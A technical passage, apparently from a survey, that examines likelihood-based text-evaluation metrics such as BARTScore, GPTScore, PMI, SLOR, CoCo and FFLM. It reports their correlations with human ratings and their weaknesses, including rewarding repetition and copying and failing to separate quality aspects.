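Yuan and colleagues also looked for bias among the 24 summarisation systems in REALSumm. Ten are extractive (they copy sentences from the article) and 14 are abstractive (they can write new ones). The researchers ranked the systems by human score and by BARTScore with CNN/DailyMail training, then compared the two rankings. BARTScore was much better at telling good systems from bad among the abstractive systems than among the extractive ones. This result concerns the order of the extractive systems and does not mean that BARTScore scored them all too low.

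Yuan and colleagues expected the weakness to matter less as abstractive systems became more common. They largely have, but language models can still copy from their sources. The REALSumm tests also used the recall version, so they provide little evidence about extractive summaries scored from the source alone. The problem may well be worse for those summaries, because any sentence copied from an article should be highly probable given that article, whether or not it belongs in a summary.

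The paper ends with the hope that metrics and systems will "co-evolve". If the same kind of model can write summaries and grade them, a better BART-based summariser can be used directly as a better metric. The gains from CNN/DailyMail training support this, because the evaluator in that variant is a summariser.

In the appendix, Yuan and colleagues report that two other pretrained models, T5 and PEGASUS, brought no improvement over BART. The large version of T5 did worse than the smaller base version on six of the seven language pairs, so a more powerful model did not necessarily make a better metric. A metric built from the same model as the system it evaluates may also share that system's faults.

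### BARTScore's standing in 2025 and 2026

BARTScore remains a respectable baseline for short texts. Lai and colleagues repeated its original tests in 2026, and these were the averages:

| Metric | Summarisation (12 tests) | Translation (7 pairs) | Data-to-text (9 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffScore, trained on CNN/DailyMail | 0.544 | 0.356 | 0.310 |
| BARTScore | 0.519 | 0.342 | 0.240 |
| GPTScore, using GPT-2 Large | 0.477 | 0.312 | 0.208 |
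| G-Eval, using GPT-4 | 0.460 | 0.306 | 0.245 |
| BERTScore | 0.273 | 0.343 | 0.207 |

BARTScore's lead over G-Eval in summarisation depends on the Newsroom data, where BARTScore averaged 0.63 and G-Eval 0.48. On SummEval, G-Eval agreed better with human ratings for three of the four aspects. More specialised metrics also beat BARTScore at their own tasks. UniEval, a trained evaluator, scored 0.600 for coherence on SummEval, compared with 0.441 for BARTScore. AlignScore, which checks factual consistency, was correct on 84.5% of Rank19.

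The margin between DiffScore and BARTScore is smaller than it looks in the table. Lai and colleagues give BARTScore 0.796 on Rank19, the score Yuan and colleagues reported for the version with prompts. Without prompts, BARTScore reached 0.836, the same as the trained DiffScore. DiffScore also uses an 8-billion-parameter model, about twenty times the size of BART. When Lai and colleagues built their metric on a different model with 7 billion parameters, it only matched BARTScore in translation and summarisation.

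BARTScore does less well in a broader comparison by Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026). *LLM-ReSum* tested 14 automatic metrics and several language-model judges on seven datasets, including scientific papers, government reports, Reddit posts and patents. It reports two versions of BARTScore but describes only the plain one. The table compares both with a majority vote of three open-weight models that gave ratings from 1 to 5. All values are Kendall's τ.

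| Dataset and aspect | BARTScore | "BARTScore-Gen" | Vote of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, accuracy | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| SummEval, coherence | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| QAGS, CNN | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| QAGS, XSUM | −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Reddit posts, accuracy | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Government reports, accuracy | 0.15 | −0.09 | 0.34 |

The judges had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and were far weaker than the best current models, yet they did better than BARTScore in most of these tests. The clearest exception is the Reddit data, where BARTScore-Gen had the highest correlation for accuracy of any method in the study. BARTScore was again weak on XSUM, as in 2021. None of the three values for government reports is statistically significant. BARTScore cuts off text at 1,024 tokens, which is an obvious handicap with such long documents.

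The gap between the two versions may matter more than either one's rank. On the CNN half of QAGS, one version's correlation is more than twice the other's, so if a paper reports "BARTScore" without naming the direction and the training, readers can't be sure what it measured. Papers also classify BARTScore differently. Nguyen and colleagues call it an embedding-based metric, while Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) group it with language models that act as judges. Their survey, *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, concludes that no single metric is reliable across tasks, and that the correlations published with new metrics are hard to compare because each team used different data and methods.

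Researchers still use BARTScore, mostly alongside other automatic metrics. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) tests BARTScore and other metrics on machine-written code comments to see whether they can separate real comments from random tokens. It also notes that descriptions of BART's training do not specifically mention code, which raises doubts about how well BART can evaluate code comments.

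Some recent work computes the score in a direction that does not suit what it is meant to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) computes the probability of a human-written explanation given a machine-written one, and describes the result as a measure of fluency and relevance. This is the recall version, which scores the human's words. It can show whether the machine's explanation covers the same content, but it measures the fluency of that explanation only indirectly, if at all.

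*Mask-to-Correct+* (2026), a paper on correcting false claims, uses BARTScore to check whether evidence supports a corrected claim. Its formula measures how probable the evidence is given the claim, although support would more naturally mean that the evidence makes the claim probable. In one example, the original claim is that the play *Exit the King* is by a man, and the corrected claim is that it is by Eugène Ionesco. The evidence names Ionesco as the author, so it supports both claims. But the name "Ionesco" is much easier to predict from the corrected claim, so that claim should score higher for being more specific, even though the original was already true.

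## GPTScore: naming the wanted quality in the prompt

BARTScore gives a summary the same score whether the user wants to assess its fluency or its factual accuracy. GPTScore uses the same calculation but is meant to score each quality separately. The user names the quality in the prompt, and the program measures how probable the candidate text is as a continuation of that prompt. Fu, Ng and colleagues propose this in *GPTScore* as a way to evaluate any quality without further training or human ratings. If naming a quality does make the score reflect it, users can evaluate a new quality by writing one new sentence.

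### The formula and a template

The score is:

GPTScore(h | d, a, S) = ∑ₜ wₜ log p(hₜ | h<ₜ, T(d, a, S), θ)

The candidate is h, and hₜ is its token at position t. The template T combines the task description d, the aspect definition a, and the context S, which can be a source or a reference, into a prompt. The evaluator's parameters are θ. The formula is the same as BARTScore's except for T, and the weights wₜ are again equal.

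Fu and colleagues use the fluency of a summary as their worked example. They define fluency with a question, "Is the generated text well-written and grammatical?", and turn the definition into a template:

*Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text: {Text} Tl;dr {Summary}*

"Tl;dr" is internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", which people often write before a short summary. GPTScore takes the phrase from one of OpenAI's example prompts.

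Suppose the article is about a bridge and the candidate is "The bridge closed Monday". The program puts both into the template and gives the result to the evaluator, but it adds up only the log-probabilities of the candidate's four words. The instruction, the article and "Tl;dr" influence those four values. To score coherence, the program replaces "fluent and grammatical" with "coherent" and scores the same four words again.

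An instruction that raises every candidate's score equally leaves the ranking as it was. Bayes' rule shows what it takes to change the ranking. Write i for the whole instruction, x for the article and y for the candidate:

log p(y | i, x) = log p(y | x) + log p(i | x, y) − log p(i | x)

The first term on the right is the score without an instruction. The last term is the same for every summary of one article, so the instruction can change the ranking only through the middle term, which is higher for a summary that makes the instruction easier to guess. Suppose summary A has a total score of −12 without an instruction, and a more fluent summary B has −14. B overtakes A only if it makes the fluency instruction more than e² (about 7.4) times as probable as A does. A difference that large seems unlikely, because hardly anyone asks for a clumsy summary. Real language models follow Bayes' rule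 only approximately, but the calculation suggests why an instruction might have little effect.

### Three procedures under one name

The prompts in the paper's appendix reveal that GPTScore is really three procedures:

| Task | Text given to the evaluator | Text it scores | Reference-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (mostly) | Instruction, source, "Tl;dr" | Candidate | Yes |
| Translation, data-to-text | Instruction, reference, "In other words," | Candidate | No |
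| Dialogue | Question about a quality, conversation | "Yes" | Yes |

For translation and data-to-text, the evaluator is prompted to rewrite a text instead of summarising it. The translation prompt for fluency is an instruction to make the following text "more grammatical and well-written". That text is the human reference, which should already be grammatical, and the score is the probability that the evaluator assigns to the machine translation as the improved version. In the appendix, Fu and colleagues also allow the opposite direction, from candidate to reference, and give reference-based prompts for summaries. They don't state which direction produced their results on REALSumm.

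In the dialogue procedure, the score is the probability of the answer "Yes" to a question about the conversation, not the probability of the candidate's words. The prompt contains a question such as "Are the responses of AI interesting?", the options "Yes" and "No", and the conversation, and it ends with "Answer: Yes". This makes the result a verdict score, although it has the same name and formula as the scores from the other two procedures.

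The two versions of *GPTScore* describe the translation procedure differently. The main text of the 2023 preprint describes scoring the candidate given the source, for both translation and data-to-text. But the same passage explains why such sources are hard to score from, which is a reason to use the reference instead, and the preprint's prompts do use the reference. The version published at the NAACL 2024 conference corrects the main text to scoring the candidate given the reference, so GPTScore's translation results are not evidence for reference-free evaluation. For single dialogue replies, the corrected version still describes scoring the candidate given the source, although its prompts end in "Yes" rather than the reply.

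### Small gains from instructions, larger gains from examples

Fu and colleagues tested 19 evaluators, ranging from Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The evaluators came from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, GPT-2 and its relatives, and Meta's OPT series. The tests covered 22 aspects and nine datasets. The paper gives the number of datasets as 37 because it counts each one once for every aspect it has ratings for. To save money on GPT-3, the researchers used random samples of 40 items from each summarisation dataset and 100 from each dialogue and data-to-text dataset.

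They compared up to three conditions: no instruction, an instruction, and an instruction with a few worked examples. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings, averaged over all 19 evaluators. Like the paper, it multiplies them by 100, so 40.2 means 0.402.

| Dataset and aspect | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, coherence | 38.0 | 40.2 | n/a |
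| SummEval, fluency | 35.8 | 37.2 | n/a |
| SummEval, factual consistency | 40.4 | 41.4 | n/a |
| SummEval, relevance | 31.3 | 32.2 | n/a |
| Newsroom, coherence | 71.5 | 71.5 | n/a |
| Newsroom, fluency | 64.0 | 64.5 | n/a |
| Translation, accuracy | 27.4 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| Translation, fluency | 10.2 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| Restaurants in Cambridge, naturalness | 27.7 | 29.8 | 33.2 |
| Restaurants in San Francisco, informativeness | 25.5 | 24.7 | 24.0 |

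The instruction usually helped, but not by much. On SummEval, it helped most with coherence, where 17 of the 19 evaluators improved and the average rose by 2.2 points. On Newsroom, an easier dataset, it made almost no difference.

A version of BARTScore trained on CNN/DailyMail scored 42.5 for coherence on the same SummEval sample. Even with the instruction, only five of the 19 evaluators scored higher, the best being a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model at 47.0. Larger models were not reliably better at evaluating coherence. With the instruction, a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored 45.2, while the 175-billion-parameter text-davinci-001 scored 40.1. Larger models did better on factual consistency, where the OPT series rose from 35.5 at its smallest size to 45.3 at its largest.

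For translation, examples helped more than instructions, adding 4.9 points to the average for fluency where the instruction had added 0.9. Each example repeats the template with another text and a good output for it, so the prompt contains samples of the wanted writing as well as a description. This resembles the effect of training BARTScore on CNN/DailyMail, on a tiny scale and without changing the model.

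Fu and colleagues warn that the choice of examples matters greatly. On the San Francisco restaurant data, examples lowered GPT-3's average correlation for fluency from 30.9 to 26.1. In translation, text-davinci-001 improved from 8.6 without examples to 17.5 with eight, and adding four more gave no further improvement. The later text-davinci-003 started at 21.3 and rose only to 21.8 with twelve examples.

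### Two versions of davinci

OpenAI's text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003 appear in the paper as models of the same size. OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-003 on human feedback, which should have made it better at following instructions. The results were mixed:

| Test, with the aspect named in the prompt | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval, coherence | 40.1 | 43.4 |
| SummEval, relevance | 34.3 | 38.1 |
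| SummEval, fluency | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| SummEval, factual consistency | 47.5 | 44.9 |
| Translation, fluency | 8.6 | 17.1 |
| Dialogue, single replies (average of 8 aspects) | 38.3 | 32.8 |
| Dialogue, whole conversations (average of 10 aspects) | 54.3 | 13.5 |

Fu and colleagues report that text-davinci-003 was significantly better at summarisation overall. On whole conversations, however, it trailed by 40.8 points, and its scores for diversity and inquisitiveness had negative correlations with the human ratings. On single replies the gap was 5.5 points. (The paper's text swaps the two gaps, but its table is clear.)

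The GPTScore paper leaves the result unexplained until OpenAI reveals more about the model and its training. The collapse occurred only on the dialogue task, where the score was the probability of "Yes". On the other tasks, which scored the candidate's own words, text-davinci-003 was sometimes better and sometimes worse, and it did worse in four of six data-to-text tests. The dialogue result may therefore reflect a problem with this model's yes/no probabilities rather than with likelihood scores. Tuning on human feedback also changes a model's probabilities in ways that can affect both kinds of score.

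On SummEval, adding the instruction lowered text-davinci-003's correlation for three of the four aspects, and the same happened on Newsroom. The drops were small, at most 0.8 points, but surprising, because a model tuned to follow instructions should have been among those that gained most.

### Does the instruction select the aspect?

GPTScore depends on the third of the five assumptions, that the conditioning text directs the score to the aspect in question. A higher correlation when the prompt includes an instruction doesn't establish this. The prompt without an instruction contains only the article and "Tl;dr", and the instruction adds both the quality, "coherent", and a description of the task, "Generate a … summary for the following text". Fu and colleagues report no condition with the task description alone, so the gain could come from either addition.

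The averages for each model family hint that the instruction helps mainly through its task description, by signalling that a summary is coming. On SummEval coherence, the instruction raised the GPT-2 family's average by 3.8 points and the GPT-3 family's by only 0.5. GPT-2 was trained only to predict text, whereas all the GPT-3 models in the study were also trained to follow instructions, so "Tl;dr" may already have given them that signal. But GPT-2 also started lower and had more room to improve, which could explain some or all of the difference.

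Naming coherence in the prompt raised the average correlation with human coherence ratings only slightly, from 38.0 for the single score that each summary gets without an instruction to 40.2.

The prompts don't separate the aspects either. For data-to-text, the informativeness prompt requires a text that "preserves key information", and the naturalness prompt requires one that is "human-like and natural". The fluency prompt combines these two phrases and doesn't mention fluency or grammar.

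Fu and colleagues deliberately added other qualities to the question of whether a reply is interesting, one at a time, starting with those whose human ratings were most closely related to those for interest. They used a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters as the evaluator.

| Qualities named in the question | Correlation with human ratings of interest |
|---|---|
| Interesting | 36.9 |
| + engaging | 40.7 |
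| + specific | 48.6 |
| + correct | 50.0 |
| + relevant | 51.3 |
| + understandable | 50.9 |
| + semantically appropriate | 51.4 |
| + fluent | 50.3 |

These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives 30.8 for the original question, which matches the paper's main dialogue results, so adding two qualities raised the score by either 11.7 or 17.8 points. With the longer question, this small evaluator also overtook text-davinci-001, which had scored 50.1 with the original question.

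The paper presents this as a way of getting more from a cheap model, and in practice it may be. But the result fits poorly with the idea that the prompt selects an aspect. "Engaging" and "specific" may spell out what the raters meant by an interesting reply. "Correct", "relevant" and "fluent" are less obviously related to interest, yet adding them did almost no harm. A prompt for general quality would produce the same pattern. The experiment used the yes/no procedure, so it provides little evidence about whether an instruction can steer the probability of the candidate's own words.

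The question used to measure whether a reply is specific is badly worded. The prompt asks "Are the responses of AI generic or specific to the conversation?" and offers "Yes" and "No" as answers. Neither makes sense, so the probability of "Yes" should be useless. Yet the three smaller GPT-3 models had their highest correlations for single replies on this aspect, at 33.7, 16.1 and 31.7. Those correlations probably didn't come from understanding the question. For text-davinci-003, specificity was the worst of the eight aspects, as one would expect from a model that responds to what the question means.

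### Why a high correlation can mislead

Human ratings of different aspects are also correlated. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied methods from educational testing to the ratings that three experts gave 17 summarisation systems in SummEval. Each expert's ratings of coherence and relevance were almost as closely correlated (0.65 to 0.71) as two experts' ratings of coherence (0.69 to 0.81).

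A metric that measured only relevance would then look like a decent measure of coherence. Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Examining Summarization Evaluation across Multiple Quality Criteria*, found that some of the high correlations between metrics and aspects are spurious, and proposed a procedure to help detect them. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) concludes that researchers must rule out such confounding before they claim that a metric measures one aspect.

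GPTScore's results are open to this objection because Fu and colleagues compare the scores from each instruction only with ratings of the same aspect, such as fluency scores with fluency ratings. The other comparisons could be made with the existing ratings. If instructions select aspects, scores from the fluency instruction should predict fluency ratings better than scores from the coherence, relevance and consistency instructions do. If all four predict fluency ratings equally well, the instructions are interchangeable.

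### What a clean test would show

Damaging one aspect of a text at a time avoids the problem that ratings of different aspects are related. For example, a tester could make two faulty copies of the summary "The bridge closed Monday after inspectors found cracks". One copy has bad grammar ("The bridge close Monday after inspectors finds cracks"), and the other changes Monday to Friday. The program scores all three texts with an instruction that names fluency, and again with one that names factual consistency.

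The grammar mistakes and the wrong day should both lower the score under either instruction, because both make the text less probable. The effect of the instruction is the difference between the two drops for the same fault. If the grammar mistakes lower the score by 3 points under the fluency instruction and by 2 under the facts instruction, the fluency instruction has made the score more sensitive to grammar. If they lower it by 3 points under both, changing the instruction has not changed that sensitivity, even if the score detects the mistakes reliably. The wrong day should lower the score more under the facts instruction. A third instruction that names no quality would serve as a control.

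Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran a large test of this kind on models that write out a rating instead of scoring by likelihood. They used GPT-4 to damage each of 1,000 good texts in 18 ways, each aimed at a particular aspect. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which aspects each kind of damage should affect. GPT-3.5 then rated the texts on a five-point scale, with a detailed definition of the aspect in the prompt. The table shows how far its average ratings fell.

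| Damage | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The definitions had some effect, since spelling mistakes lowered the grammaticality rating six times as much as the informativeness rating. But conflicting facts lowered the grammaticality rating by 2.78 points, although the grammar was intact. Putting the sentences in the wrong order, which should make a text incoherent, hardly lowered any rating.

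GPT-4 was better at noticing the intended damage but worse at ignoring damage to other aspects. Hu and colleagues found much the same confusion when they left the criterion empty, which suggests that the models have a default way of judging text and the definition only modifies it. Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. These models are now old, but a later review, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), cites further evidence that model judges often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt.

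For likelihood scores, the closest evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues. BARTScore correlated with the expert ratings on all four SummEval aspects, but the correlations were too similar to distinguish the aspects. This is expected, since their BARTScore was given no instruction. G-Eval, whose prompts do name the aspect, had a similar problem. Its coherence rating had a Kendall correlation of 0.65 with coherence and 0.75 with both fluency and relevance. With 17 systems, that gap amounts to about seven of the 136 possible pairs, so the order of the three figures could be chance. The aspects can be separated on this dataset, though, since SummaQA, a metric based on answering questions about the source, responded only to factual consistency.

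Neither study tested a likelihood score that uses an instruction, as GPTScore does. On the present evidence, a "GPTScore for coherence" is mostly a general likelihood score, slightly adjusted by the prompt. It can still help someone choose the better of two summaries. A user who needs to know whether a summary is weak in coherence or in accuracy should not rely on the difference between its scores for the two qualities.

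## Errors that an average hides, and scores that subtract a baseline

One wrong word can make a summary useless while barely changing its likelihood score. Suppose a summary gives the wrong day for the bridge's closure, and the evaluator assigns that word a probability of 0.02, where the right day would have had 0.8. The total log-probability falls by ln(0.8/0.02) ≈ 3.69. The mean per token falls by 0.46 in an 8-token text, but by only 0.05 in an 80-token text, where perplexity rises by about 5%.

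Harmless differences in wording can outweigh such a small change. Suppose another 80-token summary has every fact right, but five of its words have a probability of 0.4, while the corresponding words in the first summary have 0.8. Its total log-probability is 3.47 lower, almost as large a drop as the wrong day causes. A correct but unusual word, such as a rare surname, lowers the score as much as a wrong one if the evaluator gives both the same probability.

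Repeating an error usually lowers the score less than making it the first time. Once a summary has wrongly said that the closure is on Friday, the model gives a second "Friday" a higher probability than the first.

### Planted errors

In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) deliberately damaged good texts and checked whether the scores fell. They used Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens, human-written summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, and human translations. A metric failed a test if the damaged texts scored at least as well, on average, as the originals.

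The table shows some of the failures. Better text should have lower perplexity and a higher BARTScore. The BARTScore rows use the source-to-candidate version trained on CNN/DailyMail.

| Damage | Metric | Original texts | Damaged texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of the 10 most common four-word phrases | GPT-2 perplexity | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Random string of the 100 most common | GPT-2 perplexity | 25.6 | 18.2 |
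| Last four tokens repeated 10 times | GPT-2 perplexity | 21.8 | 15.5 |
| Last four tokens repeated 10 times | BARTScore | −1.376 | −1.486 |
| Last four tokens repeated 30 times | BARTScore | −1.376 | −1.091 |
| Whole article submitted as the summary | BARTScore | −1.376 | −0.368 |

The strings of common phrases are meaningless, yet their perplexity was far lower than that of real paragraphs. The end of a phrase such as "in the middle of" is easy to predict from its beginning, and these easy words dominate the average. He and colleagues did not find this problem in translation or summarisation, probably because random phrases have little to do with the source.

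But repetition could still raise a summary's BARTScore, even with a source. Adding ten copies of the summary's last four tokens lowered the score, as it should, but adding twenty raised it above the original, much as in Wang and colleagues' perplexity tests. The result for copied articles confirms that scoring a candidate from its source rewards copying, whether or not the copied text is a summary.

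In several cases, cutting off the end of a text also did not lower its score. Source-based BARTScore failed this test on summaries, and so did the reference-free version of Prism on passages from TED talks. Both metrics average over the words present, so missing content has no token whose probability could lower the score.

BARTScore passed most of the other tests, including those that negated sentences or swapped names, but passing only required the damaged texts to score lower on average than the originals. Each damaged text is otherwise identical to its original, so even a tiny drop is visible. Two real candidates also differ in many other words, and those differences can mask a drop of 0.05.

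He and colleagues recommend combining metrics that have different weaknesses, and they suggest some specific checks:

- **Repetition:** also report how often four-word sequences recur.
- **Copying:** reject candidates that closely match the source or have an implausible length. Adding the log-probabilities instead of averaging them also exposes a copied article (−166.3, against −83.0 for the real summary), but it favours summaries that are too short.
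- **Truncation:** also report BARTScore's recall version. This needs a reference, and one variant of it failed to penalise sentences in the wrong order.

None of these checks would catch a single false word in a long and otherwise ordinary text.

### Mistakes the evaluator would make itself

A likelihood score can penalise an error only if the evaluator assigns the error a low probability, which is the competence part of the fourth assumption. An evaluator that would make the same mistake assigns it a high probability.

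Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*, attribute many false statements in summaries to the language prior, their term for the word patterns that a model learned in training and rates as likely whatever the source contains. If the phrase "green leaves" was common in its training texts, a model may write it even when the article is about red maple leaves. An evaluator that learned the same pattern will then give the phrase a high score.

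A true statement can also score lower than a false one when the truth is unusual. Suppose an article reports that a bridge closed after inspectors found falcons nesting on it. One candidate is "The bridge closed after inspectors found falcons", and another replaces "falcons" with "cracks". Cracks are a common reason for closing a bridge, so an evaluator that makes poor use of the article might give "cracks" a probability of 0.10 and "falcons" 0.05. The rest of the sentence is the same, so the false candidate gets the higher score.

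When a claim has no source, as in a chatbot's answer to a general question, the evaluator can score it only from its training. If the training texts repeat a popular misconception, the evaluator may well assign the misconception a higher probability than the correct answer.

The most direct remedy is a better evaluator, one that would assign "falcons" a high probability given the article. Another is to subtract the probability the words would have without the article.

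### Pointwise mutual information

The subtraction is:

PMI(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the log-probability of a candidate given the source, minus the log-probability of the same candidate without the source. The first term is the usual likelihood score before any averaging. A positive PMI means that the source made the candidate more probable. Subtracting the second term removes the advantage of text that is probable regardless of the source.

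| Last word | Probability with the article | Probability without it | Log-probability with the article | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cracks (false) | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0 |
| falcons (true) | 0.05 | 0.0001 | −3.00 | 6.21 |

The article left the probability of "cracks" unchanged but made "falcons" 500 times as probable, so PMI ranks the true candidate first. This works only if the evaluator makes some use of the source. If the article had not raised the probability of "falcons", PMI would not have ranked it first.

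PMI can also undervalue true statements that are easy to guess. If the article had reported cracks and the evaluator had given that word a probability of 0.9, its PMI would have been only 2.20, about a third of the value for "falcons", although each word would be correct for its own article. Scores for different sources therefore remain hard to compare.

By Bayes' rule, PMI also equals log p(x | y) − log p(x). Since log p(x) is the same for every candidate for a given article, PMI ranks candidates by how probable they make the article. Lai and colleagues use this source-given-candidate direction to estimate coverage. It rewards candidates that reveal a lot about the source, including a complete copy.

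PMI is also a poor measure of fluency. A grammar mistake makes the candidate less probable both with and without the source, so much of the penalty cancels out. PMI is better suited to measuring factual consistency.

### SLOR: subtracting word frequency

For fluency, a different baseline makes more sense. Some words are rare everywhere, and a sentence that uses one isn't less fluent for that reason. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, subtracts the general frequency of the words and divides by the length of the sentence:

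SLOR(S) = (log p(S) − log pᵤ(S)) / |S|

Here p(S) is the probability of sentence S under the language model, and |S| is its length in tokens. The baseline pᵤ(S) is the product of the tokens' individual frequencies in a large collection of text, so it ignores their order and context.

*Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) uses two equally fluent sentences of the same length, one naming France and the other Tuvalu, to show why a score should subtract a baseline. The average log-probability will probably favour the France sentence because "France" is the more common word. Suppose "France" has a frequency of 0.0002 and a probability of 0.02 in its sentence, while "Tuvalu" has a frequency of 0.000001 and a probability of 0.0001. Each word is then 100 times as probable in its sentence as its frequency alone would suggest, so after subtracting the log of its frequency, each adds the same 4.61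 (the natural log of 100) to the total.

SLOR assumes that word frequency deserves exactly as much weight as the model's own probability, and that dividing by length removes the effect of length. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested both assumptions with a more flexible formula, MORCELA:

MORCELA(S) = (log p(S) − β log pᵤ(S) + γ) / |S|

With β = 1 and γ = 0, this is SLOR. Tjuatja and colleagues instead fitted β and γ to native speakers' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of 1,450 English sentences from a linguistics journal, half of them acceptable and half not. They tested two model families, Pythia and OPT, with up to 30 billion parameters.

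MORCELA's scores correlated with the ratings more strongly than SLOR's did for every model, and its advantage grew with model size. The largest gain in correlation was 0.17, with the two largest Pythia models. Tjuatja and colleagues report that this closed 46% of the gap between SLOR's correlation and the correlation between two groups of human raters (0.86). These figures imply correlations of about 0.49 for SLOR and 0.66 for MORCELA.

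The best value of β was below 1 for every model, and it fell as the models got better at matching the human ratings. Larger models are better at predicting rare words from context. For example, a chemical name may be rare in general but quite likely in the middle of a chemistry article. A model that predicts such words well needs less correction for frequency, so SLOR, which always applies the full correction (β = 1), favours rare words too much.

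The best value of γ was always positive. Since γ is divided by the sentence's length, it raises the scores of short sentences most, which means that plain division by length had favoured long ones. Fitting γ alone produced most of the improvement for the smallest Pythia models, while fitting β alone did little.

However, MORCELA requires human ratings and has to be fitted separately for each evaluator. The study's ratings were of single sentences chosen to illustrate points of grammar, so the fitted values may not suit summaries or chatbot replies.

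Other work also questions whether SLOR's correction suits every model. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that SLOR did not perform well with its models. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that SLOR worked best for earlier language models, but that a measure called PenLP, which corrects only for length, works better for later ones. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) gives its formula:

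PenLP(S) = log p(S) / ((5 + |S|) / 6)^0.8

The divisor is about 2.1 for a sentence of 10 tokens and about 5.0 for one of 40 tokens, so four times as many tokens make the divisor only 2.4 times as large. PenLP therefore corrects less for length than an ordinary average does, which agrees with the MORCELA result.

Even a well-chosen correction may not make unrelated sentences comparable. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) tested how well several scores separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. SLOR and the mean log-probability did best, but neither exceeded an AUC of 0.75. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so guessing would give 0.5. When two sentences were nearly identical and only one was grammatical, the models gave the grammatical one a higher probability about 80%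 of the time.

### CoCo: hiding the relevant part of the source

Xie and colleagues propose CoCo, a metric that applies the idea behind PMI to factual consistency in summaries. They rejected the obvious baseline, the probability of the summary given an empty article, because a summarisation model is not trained on empty articles and may give nearly every word a probability close to zero when given one.

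CoCo works in four steps:

1. It picks out the summary's key words, such as nouns and verbs, because words like "the" are easy to predict and would dominate the average.
2. It hides the parts of the article that relate to those words.
3. It computes each key word's probability twice, once with the full article and once with the masked one.
4. It subtracts the second probability from the first and averages the differences.

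In one example, the article reports that Tiger Woods practised at Augusta National on Monday, and the summary begins "The American", though the article never mentions his nationality. "Monday" scores 0.635 and "Augusta" 0.412, but "American" scores only 0.025, because hiding the relevant text hardly changes the word's probability. The score is low even though Woods is American, since CoCo measures whether the source supports a word rather than whether the word is true.

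Xie and colleagues compared four ways of masking. Hiding whole sentences worked best on both QAGS datasets, with Pearson correlations of 0.588 on CNN and 0.241 on XSUM, compared with 0.492 and 0.200 for the best rival metrics. Hiding single words removes too little, because the model can guess them from the surrounding text, while hiding the whole article causes a problem similar to giving the model an empty article.

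Their comparison did not include BARTScore. Yuan and colleagues reported 0.735 for BARTScore on the same CNN data, well above CoCo, although both metrics used BART trained on CNN/DailyMail. On XSUM, CoCo used a model trained on XSUM summaries and scored higher than BARTScore's 0.184. Subtracting a baseline therefore seems to help most when summaries paraphrase heavily, but the two metrics differ in too many ways to be sure.

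One of those differences is that CoCo subtracts plain probabilities instead of logarithms, so an unusual word gets a low score even when the article supports it well. In the bridge example, "falcons" would score only about 0.05, not much more than the unsupported "American", even though the article made "falcons" 500 times as probable.

CoCo also favours copied wording. *The Exploration of Knowledge-Preserving Prompts for Document Summarisation* (2023) found that CoCo scored summaries with exact words from the article higher than summaries closer to the human-written ones. This is a fault because an equally accurate paraphrase scores lower. The high score for a copied sentence isn't itself wrong, since a copied sentence is usually consistent with its source.

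### FFLM: three subtractions together

*Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model* (Jia, Ren and colleagues, 2023) combines three comparisons in a metric called FFLM. The metric uses LLaMA, a general 7-billion-parameter language model with no special training in summarisation.

- **Summary with and without the article.** This is PMI averaged over the summary's tokens, apart from the weights described below.
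- **Article with and without the summary.** An accurate summary should make the article easier to predict.
- **Summary with the article, and with the article plus a copy of the summary.** If the article already supports the summary, seeing the copy first should help little. If the summary contains something new, the copy should help a lot.

In exact terms, the first and third comparisons would rank summaries quite differently. The first subtracts the probability that the text already had under the model. The third subtracts the probability of a text that is already in the model's context. That probability should be close to 1, so the third comparison may behave much like an ordinary likelihood score.

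Jia and colleagues wanted improbable tokens to count for more, since these are often the false ones. Taking logarithms has that effect. They also multiply each token's difference by e raised to the token's probability given the other text. As printed, this weight works against their aim, because it is about 2.7 for a nearly certain token and about 1 for a very improbable one.

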